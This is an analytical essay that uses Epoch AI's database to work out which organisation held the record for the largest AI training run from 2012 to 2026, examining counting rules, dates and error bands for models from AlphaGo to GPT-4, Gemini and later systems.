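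Update compute is probably the more useful figure for studying how a network's skill depends on its training. But the larger total is better for ranking who could put the most computing into one model, because the smaller figure counts 64 GPUs and ignores what may have been 2,700 TPUs.

### Other systems in the same table

Epoch AI's totals are comparable only if it applies the same rule, whichever it chooses, to every entry. Judging by the present figures, it does not appear to have done so.

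Epoch AI lists AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go, chess and shogi, at 1.1e20 FLOP, which does seem to follow the new rule. DeepMind trained the Go version with 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, on a network about half the size of AlphaGo Zero's larger one. Those updates come to about 1.5e20 FLOP, close to the listed figure.

The self-play is much harder to estimate, because DeepMind published two different accounts of it. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, pointed out that the 2017 paper gave 21 million games and 34 hours of training, while the 2018 version gave 140 million games and 13 days. The number of batches was the same in both, and Yamashita asked whether the difference was a typing error. At 800 simulations a move, 21 million games would take about 5.7e22 FLOP and 140 million about 3.8e23. If the later numbers are right, AlphaZero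 used more compute than AlphaGo Zero, and more than GPT-3 did in 2020.

The table's figure for AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, probably doesn't follow the rule. It is 1.9e21 FLOP, three times AlphaGo Zero's, although AlphaGo Lee's networks were far smaller. Silver and colleagues describe networks with 12 convolutional layers of 256 channels, so one pass would take about 5.1e9 FLOP. To reach 1.9e21 through updates alone, DeepMind would have had to train them on about 120 billion positions. The main training stages of the previous version, AlphaGo Fan, used about 7 billion. AlphaGo Lee did train for longer, over several months, but a seventeenfold increase seems unlikely. The total probably includes self-play or comes from chip-time that covered more than the updates, so AlphaGo Lee may rank above AlphaGo Zero only because the two were counted differently.

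The table lists 1.1e23 FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which looks like a chip-time estimate. DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days and reported using 32 third-generation TPUs for each. A total of 1.1e23 implies 61 per cent utilisation if "TPU" means one chip, or 15 per cent if it means a board of four. A chip-time estimate covers everything the listed chips did, which may have included playing games as well as training.

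The table lists OpenAI Five, the system that played Dota 2, at 6.7e22 FLOP, or about 775 petaflop/s-days. This is close to the 800 that OpenAI announced in 2019.

Whether to count the computation used for play matters much less for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five because neither searches ahead. Each decision takes one pass through the network, and learning from it takes the equivalent of three, so counting play would raise the total by about a third. The increase would be somewhat larger if the opponents were older versions whose moves the system didn't learn from. Among the large runs here, the total changes by a factor of hundreds only for the Go programs that searched during self-play.

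Neural architecture search raises a similar question outside games. In 2016, Google Brain trained thousands of small networks to find a good design, nearly all of which had no further use. OpenAI counted 12,800 networks and estimated the total at 22 petaflop/s-days, or 1.9e21 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure of 2.2e21 FLOP must also include the discarded networks, since training just one would have taken only about 1.5e17. If those networks count, there seems to be little reason to exclude the 29 million games of Go.

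### Whose run it was

Cottier and colleagues counted Google and DeepMind separately, which makes sense for comparing research groups. DeepMind chose its own projects and largely made its own decision to put so much compute into Go. But Alphabet owned both, and DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on Google's cloud, so they belong together when asking which company could afford the largest run.

Who owns the developer is a better test here than whose chips it used. Crediting the owner of the chips would make GPT-4 Microsoft's run, along with anything else an independent company trained in Microsoft's data centres. Under the ownership test, Google and DeepMind count as one company, while OpenAI and Microsoft remain two.

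Anyone who counts Google and DeepMind separately also has to decide how to classify models made after the merger of April 2023. Gemini 1.0 Ultra came from the merged laboratory, so it can be treated as a continuation of both developers' work or as the work of a new one. Epoch AI classed DeepMind's models as British before the merger and Google DeepMind's as multinational afterwards.

Sorting the database by organisation splits Google's record unless the several names used for Google are merged first. In early 2024 Epoch AI reported that it had changed "Google Research" to "Google" so that a reader could find all of a company's models under one name, but the present table again uses several. It lists PaLM under Google Research, the 2020 chatbot Meena under Google Brain, and other models under Google or a combination of names.

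The names also don't always match the organisations that existed when a model came out. The table lists OpenAI as one of three developers of an experiment from December 2014, a year before OpenAI began. The experiment comes from the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method, and one of its authors later joined OpenAI. A 2021 protein model appears under both DeepMind and Google DeepMind, although Google DeepMind dates from 2023. Neither entry is close to a record, but they suggest that some names come from later versions of papers or later corrections.

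A joint run can count fully for every partner, only for the main partner, or partly for each. Epoch AI credited each partner with the whole model when it counted large models by organisation. Under that rule, partners in a record run share the record, as Microsoft and NVIDIA did with Megatron-Turing NLG.

Splitting Megatron-Turing NLG's compute between the two companies that trained it would change the ranking. The run took 8.6e23 FLOP, so each company would be credited with 4.3e23. That would still have been a record in October 2021, but DeepMind's Gopher, a language model published that December, took 6.3e23 and would have overtaken it. This method has little to recommend it, since the companies trained the whole model together. Crediting each company with the full run is better for a ranking, as long as nobody adds the companies' totals together, which would count the run twice.

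A joint paper is weaker evidence of who supplied the computing. The table lists six organisations for a 2021 protein model, including two universities, NVIDIA, Google and a US national laboratory, but that doesn't show whose chips were used to train it. Crediting SPPNet to Microsoft alone, despite its two university partners, is a judgement call, though a reasonable one in a comparison of companies.

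Leaving out universities altogether removes Oxford from the list for 2014. On September 4 of that year, Oxford researchers published VGG16, an image classifier that took 1.2e19 FLOP to train, over three times as much as SPPNet. Google's Seq2Seq passed it six days later.

Smaller companies can be left out in the same way. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August 2021. Training it took 3.7e23 FLOP, more than GPT-3, but Cottier and colleagues did not include AI21 among the ten companies they compared. Neither exclusion is easy to defend if the question is simply who ran the largest training run.

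Models built from earlier models need a separate rule. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute, which is sensible for judging what went into the finished system but would be misleading in a list of records. Meta's OPT-175B took 4.3e23 FLOP, and outside researchers could obtain its parameters. A university group that tuned it for one afternoon would appear to have carried out a run of at least that size. Even within one company, every tuned version would slightly exceed its base model and could count as a new record.

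It is better to credit the base run once, to whoever carried it out, and to count later training as a new run with only its own compute. The database doesn't do this automatically, but its links from tuned models to their base models make it possible. Epoch AI began adding these links only in late 2023, after the study by Cottier and colleagues, and now names a base model for 709 of its 3,731 entries. The training-time field already omits time spent on a base model published earlier, so dividing a tuned model's compute by its training time can give an impossibly high speed.

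### Which date to use

Epoch AI dates a model by its publication, announcement or release. It enters the 15th if only the month is known, and July 1 if only the year is known. Nearly every entry has such a date, which marks roughly when outsiders could learn about the model. But developers wait very different lengths of time before publishing.

| System | Date in Epoch AI's database | Another possible date |
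|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master | October 2017 | January 2017, when it beat top professionals online |
| OpenAI Five | December 2019 | April 2019, when it beat the Dota 2 world champions |
| Gopher | December 2021 | December 2020, when it finished training |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | August 2022, when it finished training |

AlphaGo Master won 60 games out of 60 in January 2017, but nobody outside DeepMind could estimate its compute until the AlphaGo Zero paper described its design in October. The table dates AlphaGo Zero to October 18 and AlphaGo Master, its predecessor, to October 19, which reverses their order. Silver and Hassabis announced AlphaGo Zero on the DeepMind website on the first date, and Nature published *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) on the second. On these dates, AlphaGo Master could not have held the record even if its self-play counted, because AlphaGo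 Zero, a larger run, would already have been public for a day.

The table dates AlphaGo Lee to January 27, 2016, which matches neither its match against Lee Sedol nor its publication. DeepMind published its paper on AlphaGo Fan that day. AlphaGo Lee played Lee Sedol in March 2016, and Silver and colleagues say it had not been published before their own paper.

For OpenAI Five, the choice of date could change who held the record. When OpenAI published its full paper in December 2019, AlphaStar, which used more compute, was already public. But OpenAI had announced its figure of 800 petaflop/s-days, or 6.9e22 FLOP, in April 2019, when OpenAI Five beat the world champions. No earlier model in Epoch AI's present table had reached 1e22 FLOP. April therefore seems the better date, even under Epoch AI's own rule, which allows dating by announcement. It would put OpenAI ahead for about six months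 if AlphaGo Zero's self-play is left out of the count.

An earlier public appearance is a safe date for a training run only if the compute figure is for the version shown. DeepMind showed AlphaStar in January 2019 after a league of agents had trained for 14 days. The 44-day run described in the October paper came later and used more chips, so dating its compute to January would be wrong.

The end of training is the most informative date for measuring a technical lead, because it shows when an organisation had the model. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 with twice as much compute as GPT-3, the largest language model published at the time. By training date, Gopher would have led the language models for months. It never held the record by publication date, because DeepMind waited a year to publish and Megatron-Turing NLG had appeared by then.

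OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Dating it to August would cut the gap between PaLM and GPT-4 from eleven months to four, but it would compare PaLM's publication date with the end of GPT-4's training. Google must also have finished training PaLM before publishing it in April 2022, so a fair comparison would move both dates.

A company's papers can appear in the reverse order of the work they describe. Google made FLAN by tuning LaMDA's base model, but it published FLAN in September 2021, five months before its paper on LaMDA.

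Most developers never publish training dates, and the database has no field for them. A list that used training dates where they exist and publication dates elsewhere would favour companies that disclose more. The best general rule for a list of publicly documented runs is to date each run by the first public announcement that identifies the model and allows an estimate of its compute. Known training dates are still worth giving alongside, because models published several months apart can have been trained much closer together, or at the same time.

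## The record holders from 2012 to 2023

The list below includes each model in Epoch AI's table whose estimated compute exceeds that of every earlier model. The table covers only notable models with a publication date and a compute estimate. We use its dates and current figures, and treat DeepMind as separate from Google. AlphaGo Zero isn't on the list because its current figure leaves out self-play.

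| Date | Model | Organisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 2012 | Dropout network for ImageNet | University of Toronto | 2.7e17 |
| July 12, 2012 | Unsupervised feature learner | Google | 6.0e17 |
| January 16, 2013 | DistBelief language model | Google | 2.6e18 |
| June 18, 2014 | SPPNet | Microsoft, with two Chinese universities | 3.4e18 |
| September 4, 2014 | VGG16 | University of Oxford | 1.2e19 |
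| September 10, 2014 | Seq2Seq | Google | 5.6e19 |
| December 3, 2014 | SNM-skip | Google | 3.0e20 |
| October 1, 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | DeepMind | 3.8e20 |
| January 27, 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | DeepMind | 1.9e21 |
| September 26, 2016 | GNMT | Google | 6.6e21 |
| May 2, 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Facebook | 8.7e21 |
| September 17, 2019 | Megatron-BERT | NVIDIA | 2.2e22 |
| October 23, 2019 | T5-11B | Google | 3.3e22 |
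| October 30, 2019 | AlphaStar | DeepMind | 1.1e23 |
| January 28, 2020 | Meena (level with AlphaStar) | Google | 1.1e23 |
| May 28, 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1e23 |
| August 11, 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 3.7e23 |
| September 3, 2021 | FLAN 137B (doubtful) | Google | 2.0e24 |
| April 4, 2022 | PaLM (540B) | Google | 2.5e24 |
| June 29, 2022 | Minerva (540B) | Google | 2.7e24 |
| March 15, 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1e25 |
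| November 6, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 2.2e25 |
| December 6, 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0e25 |

The record changed hands 14 times after July 2012, compared with eight changes of leader in the 2023 study's chart. Oxford, Facebook and AI21 Labs never lead in that chart.

### Images and words, 2012 to 2014

Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto set the first record of 2012 by training an image classifier with dropout, a technique that switches off a random half of a layer's units at each step so that no unit comes to depend on particular others. Training took about four days on one GPU and used five times as much compute as the largest earlier run in the table, a 2010 language model from Johns Hopkins University.

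Google's run that summer was much larger. It took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Google's researchers wanted to know whether a network could learn to recognise things in unlabelled pictures. They trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million still frames from YouTube videos, teaching it to encode and reconstruct each frame. After training, one unit responded mainly to human faces and another to cats. Google had posted a first version of the paper in December 2011, so it was probably ahead of Toronto from the start.

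AlexNet, the most famous network of 2012, never held the record because its training used only about three-quarters of the compute of Google's run. The Toronto group trained it in under a week on two gaming GPUs. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which led much of the field to take up deep learning.

In January 2013 Google researchers reported the company's next record run, which trained a language model on 6 billion words. It took 14 days on 180 cores using DistBelief, Google's software for spreading one network over many ordinary processors. The model was only a baseline in a paper about word2vec, a much less compute-intensive way to represent words as lists of numbers. One version of word2vec took two days on 140 cores and did better on a test of word analogies.

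Epoch AI's figures for these two Google runs are hard to reconcile. The feature learner took 48,000 core-days and the language model 2,520, yet the table lists more than four times as much compute for the language model. That implies about 12 billion operations a second per core for the language model and only 0.14 billion for the feature learner. This 80-fold gap is probably too large to be explained by the capacity that clusters of that time lost while machines waited for one another, though that loss was large.

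At the higher rate, the feature learner would have used about 5e19 FLOP. The true figure is probably between 6e17 and 5e19. If it was above 1.2e19, Microsoft and Oxford did not briefly take the lead in 2014, and Google led without a break until AlphaGo Fan.

Microsoft's SPPNet could classify pictures of any size. Earlier networks accepted only one size, so users had to crop or stretch everything else. SPPNet divided each picture into grids with fixed numbers of cells and summarised each cell, so the later layers always received the same amount of data. Microsoft's researchers trained each network on a single GPU in two to four weeks.

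Oxford's VGG16 passed SPPNet 78 days later. The Oxford group was testing whether more layers would make a classifier more accurate, and it used up to 19 layers of small filters. Each added layer increased the arithmetic needed for every picture, and training one network took two to three weeks on four GPUs. In 2014, a well-equipped university group could still carry out the largest publicly known training run.

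### Translation and Go, 2014 to 2016

Oxford led for six days before Google published Seq2Seq. This system reads a sentence one word at a time, turns it into a long list of numbers, then writes the translation one word at a time from that list. Google trained it on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. Each network took about ten days to train on a machine with eight GPUs, and the best results came from combining five networks. The run was large because the network had 384 million parameters, which was big for its time, and because translation needs many examples.

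The next entry, SNM-skip, probably doesn't belong on the list. It is a Google language model that predicts each word from the words just before it, including sequences with gaps. Its largest version had 62 billion parameters, an enormous number for 2014, and its training text had about 0.8 billion words. Epoch AI's figure matches the standard formula for dense models:

6 × 62 billion × 0.8 billion ≈ 3.0e20 FLOP

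But SNM-skip is extremely sparse. Each prediction uses only the parameters that match the preceding words, and Google's researchers said the method's main strength was probably how little computation it needs. The true total must be far below 3.0e20. Removing the entry doesn't change which company led, because Seq2Seq would have kept the record for Google until AlphaGo Fan.

AlphaGo Fan beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to none in October 2015. DeepMind trained it in three stages, each on 50 GPUs:

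1. For about three weeks, a network learned to predict the moves of strong human players.
2. For one day, it improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.
3. For about a week, a second network learned to predict the winner from a position.

Epoch AI's figure of 3.8e20 FLOP implies about 3 trillion operations a second for each GPU, which is plausible for the hardware of the time. The run was large mainly because the networks had to process an enormous number of positions. The October date is less certain because DeepMind didn't announce the match until January 2016. Dating the run to the announcement would extend Google's lead by nearly four months.

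AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its figure of 1.9e21 FLOP probably includes more than the network updates, so AlphaGo Lee may not have used five times as much compute as its predecessor. DeepMind trained both systems, so it held the record in either case.

Google retook the record with GNMT, which began to replace the older software behind Google Translate in September 2016. GNMT had a similar design to Seq2Seq but was much deeper, with eight layers to read a sentence and eight to write the translation. In Google's tests with human raters, it made about 60 per cent fewer errors than the older system. The run was so large because GNMT was a product, and Google trained it on its own collection of translations, which was far bigger than the public datasets that researchers used. Google did not disclose what hardware it used to train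 this production version.

### A slow period, 2016 to 2019

In the three years after GNMT, the record rose by only about a third, from 6.6e21 FLOP in September 2016 to 8.7e21 in May 2018, and then stayed there until September 2019. By comparison, Epoch AI's trend line for notable models rises more than fourfold every year.

The best-known language models of those years used much less training compute than the record. Google's BERT, published in October 2018, took 2.8e20 FLOP, about a twenty-fourth of GNMT's total. OpenAI's GPT-2 followed in February 2019 and took 1.9e21 FLOP.

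Much of the slowdown comes from leaving out self-play. If self-play were counted, AlphaGo Zero would have raised the record to about 3e23 FLOP in October 2017.

Facebook set the only new record in this period. Its researchers wanted to know how much an image classifier could learn from the hashtags people attach to their photographs, which are free, unlike human labels. They collected up to 3.5 billion public Instagram pictures, by far the largest labelled image collection at the time, and trained networks to predict the hashtags. Training took a few weeks on up to 336 GPUs. The largest network, ResNeXt-101 32x48d, had 829 million parameters. After further training on ImageNet, it achieved the highest accuracy yet on that dataset.

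Facebook held the training record for 503 days. Cottier and colleagues concluded that the company had always trailed the frontier, but they used the older AlphaGo figures.

Facebook's lead is still uncertain. Its run used only 1.3 times as much compute as GNMT, and the estimate for GNMT could easily be off by a factor of three. If GNMT took 1e22 FLOP, Google led for the whole period.

### Four record runs in eight months

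In the autumn of 2019, three organisations broke the record within 43 days. NVIDIA was first, with its Megatron models. Models were becoming too large for one GPU's memory, and NVIDIA had written software that splits each layer's arithmetic among several GPUs. It demonstrated the software by training language models of up to 8.3 billion parameters on as many as 512 V100s, and reported a sustained speed of 15.1 petaflop/s.

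The largest run by compute was Megatron-BERT, which had 3.9 billion parameters but trained on more text than the 8.3-billion-parameter model. At NVIDIA's reported speed, the run's 2.2e22 FLOP would take about 17 days. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to show that its chips could handle such a run.

Google's T5-11B took the record 36 days later. T5 treats every language task as turning one text into another, so the same model can translate, summarise and answer questions. Google used it to compare many ways of training language models, then applied the best one at a larger scale, training a model with 11 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. Google trained the models on slices of TPU Pods, clusters of up to 1,024 linked TPU v3 chips.

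The standard formula gives 6.6e22 FLOP for T5-11B, twice the figure in the table. The lower figure is right because one half of the model processes the input and the other generates the output, so each token passes through only half of the model.

DeepMind passed T5 a week later with AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II better than 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. The run was large because DeepMind trained a league of agents at once. Three main agents learned to play well against everyone, and nine others learned to find weaknesses in them or in the rest of the league. Without such opponents, an agent plays only itself and can forget how to beat strategies it no longer faces.

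Google's Meena matched AlphaStar's total compute in January 2020. Meena was a chatbot with only 2.6 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many as T5. It used so much compute because Google trained it for 30 days on a full TPU v3 Pod, repeating the same 61 billion tokens of conversation more than 160 times. The estimates for Meena and AlphaStar round to the same figure and are too imprecise to show which run was larger. If Meena was larger, Google led for the 121 days before GPT-3.

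### GPT-3 and the year after it

OpenAI published GPT-3 on May 28, 2020. It could do a new task, such as correcting grammar, after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Earlier that year, OpenAI had found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute increases, and it used GPT-3 to test how far that trend would continue. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on V100 GPUs in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

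The largest GPT-3 model took about 165 times as much compute as GPT-2 had 15 months earlier. But OpenAI had already trained at roughly this scale, since GPT-3 used less than five times as much compute as OpenAI Five.

No published run came close to GPT-3 for more than a year. The largest in the table between May 2020 and August 2021 are Google's mT5-XXL, a multilingual version of T5, and its Switch model. Each used 8.2e22 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's total and less than Google had already used for Meena. But Google and DeepMind had the means to match GPT-3, since DeepMind had trained the larger Gopher by the end of 2020 and had not yet published it.

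AI21 Labs, which sold access to its language models, ended OpenAI's first lead with Jurassic-1-Jumbo. The model was close to GPT-3 in scale, with 178 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Counting the operations gives 3.2e23 FLOP, 2 per cent more than the same count for GPT-3, although Epoch AI lists Jurassic-1-Jumbo at 3.7e23.

FLAN 137B comes next on the list only because of its inflated figure. At the corrected 3.6e23 FLOP, it would fall just short of Jurassic-1-Jumbo, and two other runs would take its place:

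| Date | Model | Organisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 11, 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 8.6e23 |
| December 23, 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with Peng Cheng Laboratory | 1.0e24 |

Microsoft and NVIDIA's training run for Megatron-Turing NLG was the first published run clearly larger than GPT-3's, and it came 501 days later. The model had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but trained on slightly fewer tokens, 270 billion. The companies trained it on Selene, an NVIDIA supercomputer built from A100 GPUs, largely to test whether their combined software could train a model that big efficiently.

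ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a language model from the Chinese company Baidu, had 260 billion parameters. Its estimated training compute is only about 16 per cent above Megatron-Turing NLG's, so Baidu's lead is uncertain too. If Baidu did lead, a Chinese company held the record for 102 days, until PaLM.

### PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini

Google took a clear lead in April 2022 with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Training took 2.5e24 FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3. Google wanted to see what new abilities would appear at that size, and found that PaLM could often solve multi-step arithmetic problems and explain jokes.

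PaLM was also a test of Pathways, Google's new system for running one job across many chips. It trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two Pods at about 46 per cent utilisation, well above that of most earlier runs of this kind.

Minerva, the next entry, is PaLM with further training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. PaLM's original training accounts for nearly all of Minerva's 2.7e24 FLOP. The additional training took about 2e23 FLOP, less than GPT-3 had used two years earlier. If we count PaLM's original training only once, Minerva is not a record run.

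Whether Minerva is counted affects when OpenAI regained the lead. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, was trained with 2.6e24 FLOP, just below Minerva and just above PaLM. Without Minerva, OpenAI would have moved ahead on November 28, 2022, which was 107 days before GPT-4. But OpenAI published neither the size of GPT-3.5 nor the amount of training data, so a difference of 4 per cent is meaningless.

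GPT-4's lead was far more certain. Its training compute was 2.1e25 FLOP, nearly eight times Minerva's and the largest increase on the list. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 8.2e24 FLOP, is about three times Minerva's total. GPT-4 accepted images as well as text and did far better than GPT-3.5 on many professional and academic exams.

OpenAI did not say why it chose that scale, but it described how it reduced the risk of wasting months on a run that turned out badly. Before the run finished, it predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

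No rival reached half of GPT-4's compute for the next eight months. Google's PaLM 2, announced in May 2023, took 7.3e24 FLOP. The start-up Inflection AI reported about 1e25 FLOP for Inflection-2 in November.

GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could process much longer texts, is listed at 2.2e25 FLOP. Epoch AI inferred that figure from benchmark scores, a method whose average error is far larger than the 5 per cent gap between the two models. There is little reason to believe that training GPT-4 Turbo took more compute than training GPT-4, but OpenAI held the record either way.

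Google DeepMind announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's competitor to GPT-4, on December 6, 2023, and probably held the record at the end of the year. The estimate of Ultra's training compute is slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4, but it is quite uncertain. Gemini handled text, images, audio and video. Google DeepMind trained Ultra in more than one data centre, which is harder than using a single site because the chips must keep exchanging their updates over slower connections.

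### How long each organisation led

Gemini was announced 4,164 days after Google's first record on July 12, 2012. Those days divide as follows if we use the main list as it stands and keep AlphaStar ahead of Meena.

| Organisation | Days in the lead | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2,240 | 54% |
| OpenAI | 706 | 17% |
| DeepMind | 572 | 14% |
| Facebook | 503 | 12% |
| Microsoft | 78 | 2% |
| NVIDIA | 36 | 1% |
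| AI21 Labs | 23 | 1% |
| University of Oxford | 6 | under 1% |

Google and DeepMind together led for 68 per cent of the time. Correcting the entry for FLAN removes 213 days from Google's total and lowers the combined share to 62 per cent, still far more than anyone else's. This supports the first half of the usual summary, at least if DeepMind counts as part of Google.

OpenAI held the lead in two separate periods. The first lasted 440 days, from GPT-3 on May 28, 2020 to Jurassic-1-Jumbo on August 11, 2021. The second lasted 266 days, from GPT-4 on March 15, 2023 to Gemini on December 6. During the 19 months in between, other organisations had larger published runs. In total, OpenAI led for 55 per cent of the time between GPT-3 and Gemini.

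Both periods could reasonably be longer. The first could run until Megatron-Turing NLG, for a total of 501 days, because Jurassic-1-Jumbo was barely larger than GPT-3. The second would be 107 days longer if GPT-3.5's training run was larger than PaLM's. OpenAI would also hold the record for about six more months in 2019 if OpenAI Five counts from April of that year. NVIDIA and Google would then lose their records from that autumn, because their runs were smaller than OpenAI Five's.

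### The record since 2023

Gemini 1.0 Ultra held the record until February 2025, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3. xAI broke its own record with Grok 4 in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, now has the largest estimated training run.

Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 1e26 FLOP. The main table gives it 3.5e26 and another Epoch AI table gives it 4.6e26, both below the 5.0e26 for Grok 4. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

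Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, as charted by Our World in Data, is about 9.4e26 FLOP, roughly 45 times GPT-4's total. OpenAI called it the company's largest training run and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra's lead is less certain than GPT-4's was in 2023. About half of Epoch AI's notable models have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models, so another company may already have trained something larger.

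## Testing how firm the ranking is

A reader can test the claim that OpenAI had the largest training run in the summer of 2020 by first rebuilding the list of record holders under other reasonable rules and seeing whether OpenAI still comes first. The reader can then work out how likely it is that errors in the estimates have reversed the order, and finally consider whether someone could have trained a larger model without publishing it.

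### Changing the rules

Each row below changes one rule and otherwise keeps the figures and dates in Epoch AI's current table. The last column is the share of the 4,164 days from July 2012 to Gemini's announcement.

| Rule changed | When OpenAI leads | OpenAI's days | Google and DeepMind together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | May 2020 to August 2021; March to December 2023 | 706 | 68% |
| AlphaGo Zero at 3.4e23 FLOP, with self-play | March to December 2023 | 266 | 91% |
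| AlphaGo Zero at 1.5e23 FLOP, OpenAI's 2018 estimate | No change | 706 | 80% |
| Google and DeepMind counted as one company | No change | 706 | 68% |
| FLAN at 3.6e23 FLOP, the same as LaMDA | No change | 706 | 62% |
| GPT-4 dated to August 2022, when training ended | May 2020 to August 2021; August 2022 to December 2023 | about 920 | 62% |

Only the higher AlphaGo Zero figure removes one of OpenAI's two leads. If AlphaGo Zero used 3.4e23 FLOP, DeepMind takes the record in October 2017 and keeps it for 1,393 days, until AI21 Labs releases Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August 2021. GPT-3 never leads, because it used about 8 per cent less compute than that AlphaGo Zero figure. Facebook and NVIDIA drop off the list.

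With OpenAI's lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind holds the record for 953 days, until GPT-3. Epoch AI's paper on compute trends cites a third estimate, which lies between the other two. Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which would put AlphaGo Zero at about 2.1e23 FLOP.

If self-play counts, whether OpenAI led in 2020 depends on details that DeepMind never published. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games with 1,600 simulations a move, so its self-play used more compute than GPT-3's training if the average game lasted more than about 199 moves. If AlphaZero played 140 million games, it would have used 3.8e23 FLOP, slightly more than Jurassic-1-Jumbo, and DeepMind would still have led after AI21 released that model.

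Counting Google and DeepMind as one company cuts the number of times the record changes hands from 14 to 11 but doesn't affect OpenAI's dates.

Correcting the figure for FLAN changes who led between August 2021 and April 2022. AI21's lead grows from 23 days to 61. Microsoft and NVIDIA then lead for 73 days with Megatron-Turing NLG, and Baidu leads for 102 with ERNIE 3.0 Titan. But this order depends on how much compute AI21's Jurassic-1-Jumbo used. If it took only 3.2e23 FLOP, as counting operations suggests, FLAN would take the record even after its correction, and Google would hold it for 38 days before Megatron-Turing NLG.

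Dating GPT-4 to the end of its training adds about seven months to OpenAI's second lead. But the same rule should then apply to Gopher, which finished training in December 2020, and that cuts OpenAI's first lead from 14 months to about seven.

Google and DeepMind's combined share stays above half throughout. Correcting FLAN and moving GPT-4 to August 2022 at the same time lowers it to 57 per cent.

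### From error bands to probabilities

All of those lists treat the estimates as exact. To allow for error, we can use Epoch AI's confidence labels, each of which has a 90 per cent range. The range extends by a factor of about 3 either way for an estimate labelled Confident, and about 30 for one labelled Speculative.

Errors in compute estimates mostly multiply, since a wrong utilisation or chip count scales the whole total. It therefore makes sense to treat them as normally distributed in the logarithm of the compute. In a normal distribution, 90 per cent of cases fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so:

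standard deviation (σ) = half-width of the band in orders of magnitude ÷ 1.645

This gives 0.304 for a Confident estimate and 0.912 for a Speculative one. If the errors in two estimates, A and B, are independent, then:

probability that A is larger = Φ( log₁₀(A ÷ B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

GPT-4's estimated training compute is 2.1e25 FLOP, with a Speculative band, and PaLM's is 2.5e24 FLOP, with a Confident band. GPT-4's estimate is 8.4 times as large, a gap of 0.92 orders of magnitude. The combined standard deviation is 0.96 orders of magnitude, so the gap is 0.96 standard deviations and the probability that GPT-4's run was larger is about 0.83. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4 both have Speculative bands, and their estimates differ by 0.38 orders of magnitude with a combined standard deviation of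 1.29. The probability that Gemini's run was larger is only about 0.61.

These labels are roughly right. *Compute-intensive models* marks GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as Speculative. PaLM should count as Confident under Epoch AI's rules, because Google published its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on.

However, Epoch AI has not labelled its largest models consistently. In its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, it labels GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra "Low-precision", a term that its guide to the labels does not define. The same list rates ByteDance's Doubao-pro "High-precision", but *Compute-intensive models* rates it "Speculative". The best evidence for what "Low-precision" means is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has that label and a stated range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, about threefold either side of its estimate.

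Epoch AI's narrower range for GPT-4, 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP, corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.22. Using it changes the results considerably.

| Comparison | Bands | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 larger than PaLM | Speculative for GPT-4, Confident for PaLM | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 larger than PaLM | GPT-4's own range, Confident for PaLM | 0.99 |
| Gemini larger than GPT-4 | Speculative for both | 0.61 |
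| Gemini larger than GPT-4 | Speculative for Gemini, GPT-4's own range | 0.66 |
| Gemini larger than GPT-4 | Threefold for Gemini, GPT-4's own range | 0.84 |

If the leaked figures are roughly right, GPT-4's training run was almost certainly larger than PaLM's. Gemini's was probably larger than GPT-4's, but nobody outside Google and OpenAI should be very confident of that.

Many earlier changes of leader are much less certain than the one that came with GPT-4. The probabilities below use the Confident band for every estimate, which is too narrow for some of them.

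| Later run | Earlier run | Ratio of estimates | Probability that the later run was larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ResNeXt-101 32x48d | GNMT | 1.3 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3 | AlphaStar | 2.8 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3 | AlphaGo Zero, with self-play | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Megatron-Turing NLG | 1.2 | 0.56 |
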